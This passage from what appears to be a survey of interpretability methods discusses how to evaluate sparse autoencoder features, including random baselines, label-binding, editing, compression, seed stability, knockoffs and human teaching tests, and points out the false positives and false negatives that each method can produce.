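Korznikov and colleagues compare a baseline with a fully trained SAE. The baseline scored 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. They conclude that current scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

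That conclusion seems right, but the summary makes the baselines look stronger than they are. Its 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing come from different baselines. The SAE with fixed directions scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the one with nearly fixed directions scored 0.73 on editing and 0.66 on probing. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. In 30 comparisons across three layers and two designs, the trained SAE was significantly better at explaining variation in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

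The baselines also have to suit the score. Sparse probing uses only how strongly the latents fire, and Chanin found that shuffling an SAE's directions hardly changed its probing score. An SAE with random directions but a trained encoder can therefore do well at probing, because it has learned when to fire. An SAE with a random encoder is a better comparison. It scored 0.64, about 60% of the way from guessing (0.50) to the trained SAE's 0.72. That is still high for latents with random firing patterns, but with 73,728 of them to choose from, some will match a label by luck.

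For editing, where directions matter, the SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.55, well below the trained SAE's 0.72. The scores were much closer in a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, where the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51. But an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because half of the score is for leaving other attributes unchanged, so the close scores in that layer may only mean that none of the edits worked.

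The SAE with nearly fixed directions isn't very random. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature almost certainly lies outside every latent's allowed range, so no latent could line up with it exactly, but many could still learn to point partly towards it.

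Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, and the results don't show that SAEs learn nothing. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new SAE and comparing the scores one by one. When a dictionary is scored against human labels, the baselines show how high it can score without having learned the right features. The baselines can't show that a low-scoring dictionary is bad, because a correct dictionary that divides things up differently from the labels could also score no higher than a random one.

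### Releasing nodes from their labels

The second network test, which Peel and colleagues call the neoSBM, is for labels that seem relevant but don't match the detected communities. It starts with every node in its labelled group and gradually makes it cheaper for nodes to leave. For each cost, an algorithm looks for the division that maximises

L_neo = L_SBM + q × log(θ / (1 − θ))

L_SBM is the log-likelihood of the division under the ordinary blockmodel, and q is the number of nodes released from their labels. The penalty for releasing a node depends on θ, which is set between 0 and 1. It is 4.6 units of log-likelihood at θ = 0.01, 2.2 at 0.1, and zero at 0.5. Releasing five nodes at θ = 0.1 is therefore worthwhile only if their new groups raise L_SBM by more than 11.

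The researcher plots L_SBM against θ. A steady rise means the communities are a refinement of the labels, reached by moving a few nodes at a time. If L_SBM stays flat and then jumps, many nodes must move together before the fit improves. The labels and the communities then lie on separate peaks of the likelihood, which suggests they capture different structure.

The earlier example of two clubs shows why jumps occur. Under the plain blockmodel, the division by club scored −64.7 and the division into leaders and followers scored −51.3. If we start from the clubs and move one person to the other group, the score falls to −69.8 at best, and moving a leader lowers it to −81.2. Nine of the 18 people have to change groups to reach the better division, and moving them one at a time would first lower the score.

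Peel and colleagues found the same pattern in Zachary's Karate Club, using the factions as labels. Both the plain and the degree-corrected versions of the test first moved a single member. The degree-corrected version then stopped because it had reached its best division. The plain version stayed at that division until θ was large enough, then jumped to the division into leaders and followers.

They also built an artificial network of four communities, each with a well-connected core and a sparser periphery. Its landscape had four peaks, the highest of which was the division into the four communities. The labels corresponded to the lowest peak, which put the peripheries of all four communities in one group. As θ increased, the log-likelihood jumped three times, once for each new peak.

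Peel and colleagues ran the test on the lawyers' friendship network twice, starting once from the office labels and once from the law school labels. The path from the law schools reached the best division without a plateau, but the path from the offices first plateaued at an intermediate peak and then jumped to the best division. They concluded that law school was more closely associated with the network's large-scale structure than office was.

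Mangold and Roth reached the opposite conclusion, and the first test supports them. Under the plain blockmodel, the p-value for friendship was below 10⁻⁶ for office but 0.134 for law school. A smooth path doesn't show that the starting labels are good, because labels unrelated to the network probably lie on a slope, not a peak, and a search can often climb steadily from there. The path is informative only once the labels have passed the first test, and comparing it with paths that start from shuffled labels would be useful.

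### A possible release test for features

A version for features could begin with an SAE in which some latents have fixed directions, which researchers would derive from labelled examples. All the other latents would learn freely. They would then train the SAE with the loss

loss = reconstruction error + sparsity penalty + c × (number of released latents)

and repeat this for lower and lower values of c. A released latent could take any direction. The quantity to plot would be the first two terms, which make up the ordinary SAE loss. If it fell steadily while the latents turned only slightly, the learned features would be a refinement of the labels. If it stayed flat and then dropped as several latents changed direction together, the labels and the features would probably capture different structure. This is a proposal, and the examples below are calculations, not experiments.

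The ten names in a circle give an example of a jump. Suppose the labels are for pairs of neighbours, such as "the recipient is Mary or Sue", but the SAE's loss would be lower with one latent per name. If we replace only the latent for Mary and Sue with one for Mary, the SAE can no longer reconstruct Sue properly. With λ = 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.47 when Sue is the recipient and falls by only 0.06 when Mary is. If we replace all ten latents, the SAE can reconstruct every name exactly, and the loss falls by 0.06 for each. Releasing all ten latents could therefore help even though releasing one would bring almost no benefit.

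In that example, the pairs were the model's own features, so the labels were right and the SAE moved away from them. The test could show that the two dictionaries differ, but not which one the model uses.

A steady improvement can be misleading too. In the toy example of feature absorption, the labelled directions for "starts with S" and "short" matched the true features. If we release the latent for "short", it can turn towards the S direction, lowering the sparsity penalty at every step while the reconstruction stays perfect. This makes the dictionary worse, though it would look like a refinement of the labels. The network version has a similar weakness, because it ends at whichever division scores best under its blockmodel.

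There are also practical difficulties:

- In a network, a node that stays in its labelled group can't join another. In an SAE with tens of thousands of free latents, others could learn the preferred features while the fixed ones went unused. The loss would then hardly change on release, even if the labels were useless. Researchers would have to limit the number of free latents or check how often the fixed ones fire.
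- SAE training can settle on different solutions with different random seeds, and this could look like a jump. Running the test in both directions, from fixed to free and back, with several seeds would help to detect this.
- Different ways of deriving a direction from the same labels can give different starting points.

The results from Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the test would also need a random control. They varied how far each direction could move from its random starting point. As the minimum cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.9 to 0.8, the share of variation explained rose from 0.69 to 0.73 to 0.79, and it reached 0.85 with no limit. This improvement occurred even though the starting directions meant nothing, so labelled directions would have to behave differently from random ones, for example by starting with a lower loss or moving less when released.

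### SAEs bound to labels

The proposed test would begin by fixing latents to labels. Several published methods also do this, but they do so to produce latents that people can use. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on GPT-2 activations for questions about 1,000 fictional people. Each question was about one of six attributes, such as birth city or employer. The SAE had 10,000 free latents and six reserved ones, one for each attribute.

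They first trained the SAE without labels. They then added three terms to the loss: one to make the right reserved latent fire for each question, one to reduce correlations between reserved and free latents, and one to make the reserved latents useful for predicting the answer. In the middle of the model, the right latent was the most active of the six on every test question, and on 91% of questions with unfamiliar wording. Strengthening a different latent changed the answer to that latent's attribute 85% of the time. For example, the model would answer a question about someone's birth date with the name of their university.

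An ordinary SAE spread each attribute over hundreds or thousands of latents. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match comes from the supervised training and doesn't necessarily reflect how the model organises the information, so the spread doesn't necessarily mean that the ordinary SAE failed to find six simple features. Without the term that ties latents to attributes, the match fell to one in six, the level of guessing. They also got nearly the same match without first training the SAE on unlabelled activations, so the match doesn't depend on what an ordinary SAE would learn.

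Binding failed in the first layer, where the right latent was the most active on only 24% of questions. Labels can't produce a match if the activations lack the necessary information. Successful binding is therefore evidence that the labels are relevant, much like a successful probe, but it doesn't show whether the model divides the information the way the labels do.

Other designs give the labels more or less control. *Concept-SAE* (Ding et al., 2025) uses one part of the system to represent labelled concepts in images, such as "bear head", and a free part to capture what those concepts leave out. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) use no free latents in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*. They give each concept a block of ten latents that can be active only when the concept is labelled as present. Using about 1,500 prompts for the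 image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, they could change a character's hair colour in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, although the edits sometimes altered other parts of the picture. Without free latents, an SAE can't reveal an unlabelled feature, except perhaps as a reconstruction error that the labels can't explain.

Researchers could first try the release test on AlignSAE, which would take few resources. After binding the six latents, they could remove the three label-based loss terms and continue training on reconstruction and sparsity alone. If the latents stayed close to their labelled directions, while latents started from random or shuffled-label directions drifted away, the labels would match a division that the SAE can maintain without them. If the labelled latents drifted too, that would be evidence that the match depended on the supervision, but not that the labels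 were wrong about the model.

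## Evidence about features that does not rely on labels

A label-based score can't show whether the labels or the latents are at fault, so researchers need other kinds of evidence. They can check whether latents give control over the model, whether a dictionary describes the activations in few bits, whether repeating the training produces the same latents, and whether anyone can learn what a latent responds to. Each check can produce false positives, where a faulty latent or dictionary passes, and false negatives, where a good one fails.

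### Editing a model without interpreting its latents

Makelov and colleagues designed their editing test to also work for dictionaries that divide a task in unfamiliar ways. To change the recipient from Mary to Ann, for example, an algorithm can subtract latents active for the original prompt and add latents active for the same prompt with Ann as the recipient. It chooses these latents, up to a fixed number, separately for each prompt, so the dictionary doesn't need a latent for Mary.

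The imaginary dictionary of neighbouring pairs shows why this is fairer than F1. Mary shares one of her two latents with Ann and the other with Sue, so the best F1 for "the recipient is Mary" was only 0.67. But the algorithm can turn Mary into Ann with two changes, by removing the latent Mary shares with Sue and adding the one Ann shares with her other neighbour. Turning Mary into someone further round the circle takes four. All of these edits are exact, so the dictionary would pass a test that allows six changes.

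The dictionary that memorises whole prompts only needs to swap one latent for another, so counting changes alone can give a false positive. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction the removed latents accounted for. An edit with the memorising dictionary removes the whole reconstruction, while an edit with the labelled directions removes only the recipient's part.

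Makelov and colleagues tried the test on SAEs trained on the indirect-object prompts. Changing two, four or six latents could switch the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient. Removing one direction and adding another from the labelled dictionary worked better. With SAEs trained on general web text, it often took 32 or more changes to produce a clear effect, and these edits sometimes replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. The researchers had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly, so better-tuned SAEs might perform better.

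For a baseline, they trained SAEs on the same prompts but froze the directions at their random starting values. The baseline SAEs did much worse than the ordinary ones, which suggests that the ordinary ones had learned useful directions. However, the baseline SAEs did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text. Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines also came close to trained SAEs on some editing scores, so an editing result means little without such a comparison.

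Makelov and colleagues then limited the algorithm to the latents with the highest F1 for the property they wanted to change. In the SAEs trained on the task, this worked nearly as well as letting it choose from all latents, so picking latents by their labels missed little that was useful for editing on this task.

The test doesn't use labels to choose latents, but people still choose which properties to edit. It gives a dictionary no credit for making other properties easy to change, even if the model relies on them. The search can also cause false negatives. Finding the best set of changes is too slow in general, so Makelov and colleagues used a greedy algorithm, which can miss a good combination.

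### Side effects

Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses (necessity), whether activating it alone produces the concept (sufficiency), and whether it affects only that concept (specificity). A good feature can fail the necessity check because the model may express the same concept through another feature.

A latent can score high against labels and still fail the third check. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested several SAE designs on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using sentences generated with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most latents were informative about only one of these four concepts, but each concept was spread over several latents.

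Mueller and colleagues then took the latent that correlated best with each value of a concept, such as "past tense" or "science", and set it to five times its highest normal strength. They measured the effects with probes on the model's last layer. They defined selectivity as the size of the intended effect divided by the total size of the effects on the other three concepts. When the concepts were nearly uncorrelated in the training data, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the design and the model. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, but they are spread over seven to nine other values, so a typical side effect is about half as large as the intended one.

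Two latents can act independently of each other even when each has side effects on other concepts. When Mueller and colleagues strengthened two latents at once, the joint effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects.

These results come from four concepts in artificial sentences, and gentler edits might have had fewer side effects. A latent whose edits affect other concepts may still be a good detector. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that the latents detecting a concept in the input are mostly different from those controlling it in the output. If so, rejecting a good detector because it steers badly would be a false negative.

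Another approach predicts a latent's effect from the model's weights, without using any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated which output tokens each latent's direction makes more likely. They flagged a latent if its top tokens were similar to one another, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezing", and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. They set flagged latents to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much the score of each latent's top token changed. The change was larger for the flagged latent than for a comparable unflagged one in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

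This confirms that the predictions hold when the model runs, but some of the gap is expected because the flagged latents were selected for pointing at particular tokens. The method flagged only about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models. Liu and Deng warn that the rest may also have precise roles, such as determining which earlier words the model attends to. If they do, treating them as meaningless would be another false negative.

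### Causal tests that any network can pass

Some causal tests compare a network with a proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined a common version of this test. For the indirect-object task, the proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. The experimenter trains a reversible map that turns each activation into a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold this variable. The experimenter then copies those numbers from one prompt to another, reverses the map and checks whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

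Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, under fairly mild assumptions every network that solves a task passes the test for any algorithm that solves the same task. In their experiments, even networks that didn't solve the task could pass the test. With a sufficiently complex map, language models with random weights scored 100%.

This is possible because a random network's activations still contain the prompt in scrambled form. A powerful enough map can unscramble the prompt, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and select an activation that produces this answer. Anyone relying on the test would then mistake the map's computation for the network's.

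When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the largest model they tested came close to a perfect score only once it was fully trained. Editing with SAE latents is similarly restricted, because it adds and subtracts fixed directions. But the restriction assumes that the model stores its variables linearly. If it doesn't, a linear test can reject an algorithm that the model uses. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex the map should be.

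### Counting bits

*Interpretability as Compression* judges an SAE by how briefly it describes activations. Imagine sending activations to a friend who already has the decoder. For each token, you send the list of active latents and their strengths. If L latents are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the cost is at most about

L × (B + log₂ D)

The term log₂ D is the number of bits needed to say which latent is meant. The table compares three ways of sending activations from GPT-2, with seven bits for each strength:

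| Method | Numbers sent per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| An SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| The original activation, without an SAE | 768 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, but that figure comes from multiplying the seven bits by the 1,999 needed to identify the latent, whereas the formula adds them. With the correct figure, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a smaller margin. The SAE's copy also explains only 93% of the variation, while the other two methods are exact. But the table leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder, and a dictionary with a latent for every text would need an impossibly large number of them.

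The paper also applies this approach to images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs of different sizes with the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that occur in several digits. Denser SAEs learned small fragments, and sparser ones learned nearly whole digits.

Description length can also indicate when to split a latent. Suppose "French" and "contract" each apply to 20% of inputs. An SAE could have one latent for each, or it could have three latents that are never active together: French only, contract only, and French contract. If we ignore strengths and record each latent separately, a latent that is active on a share p of inputs costs h(p) bits per input, where h is the function from the blockmodel entropy test. The totals depend on how often the two properties occur together:

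| Inputs with both properties | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.44 bits | 1.51 bits |
| 15% | 1.44 bits | 1.18 bits |

Splitting makes the description longer when French contracts make up 4% of the data, the share we would expect if the two properties were unrelated, and shorter when they make up 15%. Counting only active latents would favour three latents in both cases, since the average number active falls from 0.40 to 0.36 at 4% and to 0.25 at 15%. Minimising description length therefore prevents some unnecessary splitting. But at 15% it favours a latent for French contracts even if the model represents the two properties separately, which would be a false positive.

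Feature absorption causes a similar problem. Suppose 10% of words start with S and 2% are the word "short". If the S latent fires on all the S words, recording it and the "short" latent separately takes h(0.10) + h(0.02) = 0.610 bits per word. If it skips "short", recording them takes h(0.08) + h(0.02) = 0.544 bits, so the absorbing dictionary gives a shorter description.

The paper suggests a better code for nested concepts, which records the narrow latent only when the broad one is active. With this code, the dictionary without absorption needs h(0.10) + 0.10 × h(0.20) = 0.541 bits, slightly fewer than the absorbing one. Which dictionary needs fewer bits therefore depends on the code as well as the activations. The researcher has to choose the code, and a poor choice can make a correct dictionary look wasteful.

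A dictionary's description can also be short because it omits something that affects the model's output. Researchers compare SAEs at a fixed level of error, and a weak feature may contribute so little to the activation that an SAE can drop it without exceeding that level. For example, Makelov and colleagues' SAEs missed most of the givers' names, although the names affected the model's answer. *Interpretability as Compression* also lets researchers define error as the loss in the model's predictions, which would penalise such omissions more.

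### Do the same latents come back?

If an SAE discovers features that are really in the model, one might expect a second SAE to discover them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random seed that set their starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both methods chose the same pair and both cosines were at least 0.7.

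Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs for the much smaller Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 latents, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with more latents. It was also higher for SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activation strength than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active.

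Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs. With suitable design choices, they reached an agreement of 0.80 (1 is perfect) for TopK SAEs on a language model. This score measures the similarity of whole dictionaries, so it isn't comparable with the share of latents above a cutoff. On artificial data, higher agreement went with better recovery of the true features. Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting stability across seeds.

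A latent that appears in only one run may still be meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's unshared latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. The second SAE had nothing similar. If the model represents this property, the recurrence test gave a false negative.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to study such latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable ones fired less often and more often followed surface details, such as a fragment of a word. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones.

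In each run, the unstable latents together covered much the same region of the activation space, but each SAE divided it up differently. For example, suppose a model uses a plane to store the days of the week. One SAE might learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can describe every point in the plane, but the closest directions are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none would count as a match. The plane would still be a real finding, even though no single latent recurs.

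### Could a recurring latent be an artefact?

Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7, so a shared bias is a more plausible explanation for a match than luck. Changing the seed leaves the loss, the design and the data the same, so any mistake that lowers the loss can recur in every run.

In the toy example of absorption, the absorbing dictionary had the lower penalty regardless of the seed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with too few active latents moved away from the correct features even when training started from them. Makelov and colleagues found many small latents for the order of two names, and these were also similar across seeds, so we can't tell from their recurrence whether the split is an artefact.

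The SAEs being compared may even share a random seed. Every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same one. Other researchers had matched latents between SAEs on neighbouring layers of these models, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed helped produce those matches.

A latent may also recur because of a regularity in the text that the model has not learned to use. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and others, who found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights still had latents with plausible descriptions. A useful control would be to train several SAEs on such a model and see how often their latents recur.

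Researchers can guard against shared biases by varying more than the random seed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, for example, found that about 70% of the directions in one size of SAE had close matches in every larger size. Agreement across sizes is better evidence than agreement between SAEs that differ only in seed, although a bias common to all sizes could still produce it.

### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs to limit false discoveries, which are latents that seem related to a task only by chance. For each latent, the method creates an artificial variable with the same correlations to the other latents but no extra information about the task. A latent counts as relevant only if it is clearly more strongly related to the task than its artificial counterpart.

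Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative. He selected the 512 latents with the highest average activity, added a knockoff of each, and trained a classifier on both sets to predict the labels. For each latent, he then subtracted the size of its knockoff's weight in the classifier from the size of its own.

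If a latent is irrelevant, this difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative differences is therefore an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. The method looks for the lowest cutoff t at which

(1 + number of differences at or below −t) / (number at or above t) ≤ 0.1

This keeps the expected share of false discoveries at 10% or less. The cutoff was 0.158, and 129 latents passed, so at most 11 had differences of −0.158 or lower.

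Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of these latents carry real information about sentiment, and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the labels are about sentiment, and a latent that detects French would fail this test however accurate it was. Also, if two latents carry the same information, the classifier may give all the weight to one of them, and the other would wrongly fail.

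False positives are also possible. The 10% guarantee assumes that the knockoffs imitate the latents well, but Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, while SAE latents are often exactly zero. A latent can also predict sentiment even if the model doesn't use it for that purpose. Knockoffs are therefore more a safeguard for label-based evidence than an alternative to it.

### Scoring latents without describing them

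Automated interpretability gives a latent a low score if nobody can find a good description of it. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) evaluate latents without descriptions. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell the passages that activate it from those that don't, even if they can't put the difference into words.

In Paulo and Belrose's main test, a judge sees five short passages, four that activate the latent and one, the intruder, that does not. Random guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges and averaged 64% on 105 latents from a small language model. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. It was highest, at 78%, for passages that activated the latent most strongly.

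The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents in much the same order as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs less compute, which measures whether a small embedding model places the passages that activate a latent close together. Its scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the human scores at first, and 0.78 after they trained the embedding model for the task.

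A latent that matches no label and has no name can do well on these tests, as long as its pattern is visible. But each passage is only 32 tokens long, so the judge may not see enough text to discover the rule a latent follows. For example, a latent that records whether the number of opening brackets so far is odd or even could follow that rule perfectly and still get a low score.

The test can also produce false positives. Like sparse probing, it uses only information about when a latent fires, so it can't detect wrong directions. The standard of comparison is also still human evaluation, which Paulo and Belrose call the "gold standard". They see it as good news that language models didn't find patterns that people missed, but such patterns would be among the most interesting results for anyone looking for unfamiliar features.

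### New words for a model's concepts

Researchers can give the model a new word instead of looking for an existing one that fits. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt describes experiments with Geirhos, Tafjord and Kim on these "neologisms". They freeze a language model and train only the list of numbers that represents one new word, so that using the word to request a kind of answer produces responses like those in a set of examples. They then ask the model what the word means.

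In one experiment, the examples were very short, single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma-3-4B for synonyms of the new word, it gave "lack". They thought this was wrong until they asked the model for a "lack answer" on how to make tiramisu. It replied with a few clipped words, closer in tone to the examples than its reply when asked for a single sentence. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a different model, also gave an unusually short recipe.

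Hewitt calls such words "machine-only synonyms". A human judge would have rejected "lack" as a description of short answers, and it would have scored poorly on a label-based measure. Putting the word back into a prompt tests the description by its effect on the model, so it doesn't have to make sense to a person.

Substitution also has weaknesses. Many odd requests might make a model's answers shorter, so a test that measured only length could accept a word that had little to do with the trained concept. Conversely, a model may use a concept without being able to describe it, in which case a failed description would not be evidence against the concept. Hewitt acknowledges that researchers don't yet know when models can produce such descriptions.

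The experiments also began with examples that people had chosen, so they didn't test features discovered inside a model. Researchers could extend the method by strengthening an SAE latent, collecting the model's responses and training a new word on them. If the model's description of the word had the same effect as the latent, that would provide evidence about the latent without a label or a human reader.

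### Teaching grandmasters

Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero's choices between better and worse lines of play, then tried to teach some of them to four leading grandmasters. The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated the concepts, where the right answer was AlphaZero's move. They then studied puzzles together with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. All four did better on the final set than on the first.

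This evidence is unusual because the players learned from examples without being given a definition. If a direction had grouped unrelated positions, studying some of them should not have helped with others. But the players could also have improved through practice, or by learning what kind of move AlphaZero tends to prefer. A comparison with puzzles chosen by a random direction would help separate these explanations. With only four players, any estimate of the average gain would also be rough.

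Teaching makes the evaluation depend on human abilities again, though less than labeling does, because people only need to be able to learn the concept rather than already have it. Features too complicated for people to learn from a few examples would still fail. Such a failure would be a false negative if the goal is to find out what the model represents, but it would be relevant if the goal is to give people a concept they can use.

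The student can also be another network. Before teaching the grandmasters, Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves. A concept that the network learned but the grandmasters didn't might be real but beyond them. If only the grandmasters improved, they might have found a useful pattern in the puzzles other than the one AlphaZero represents.
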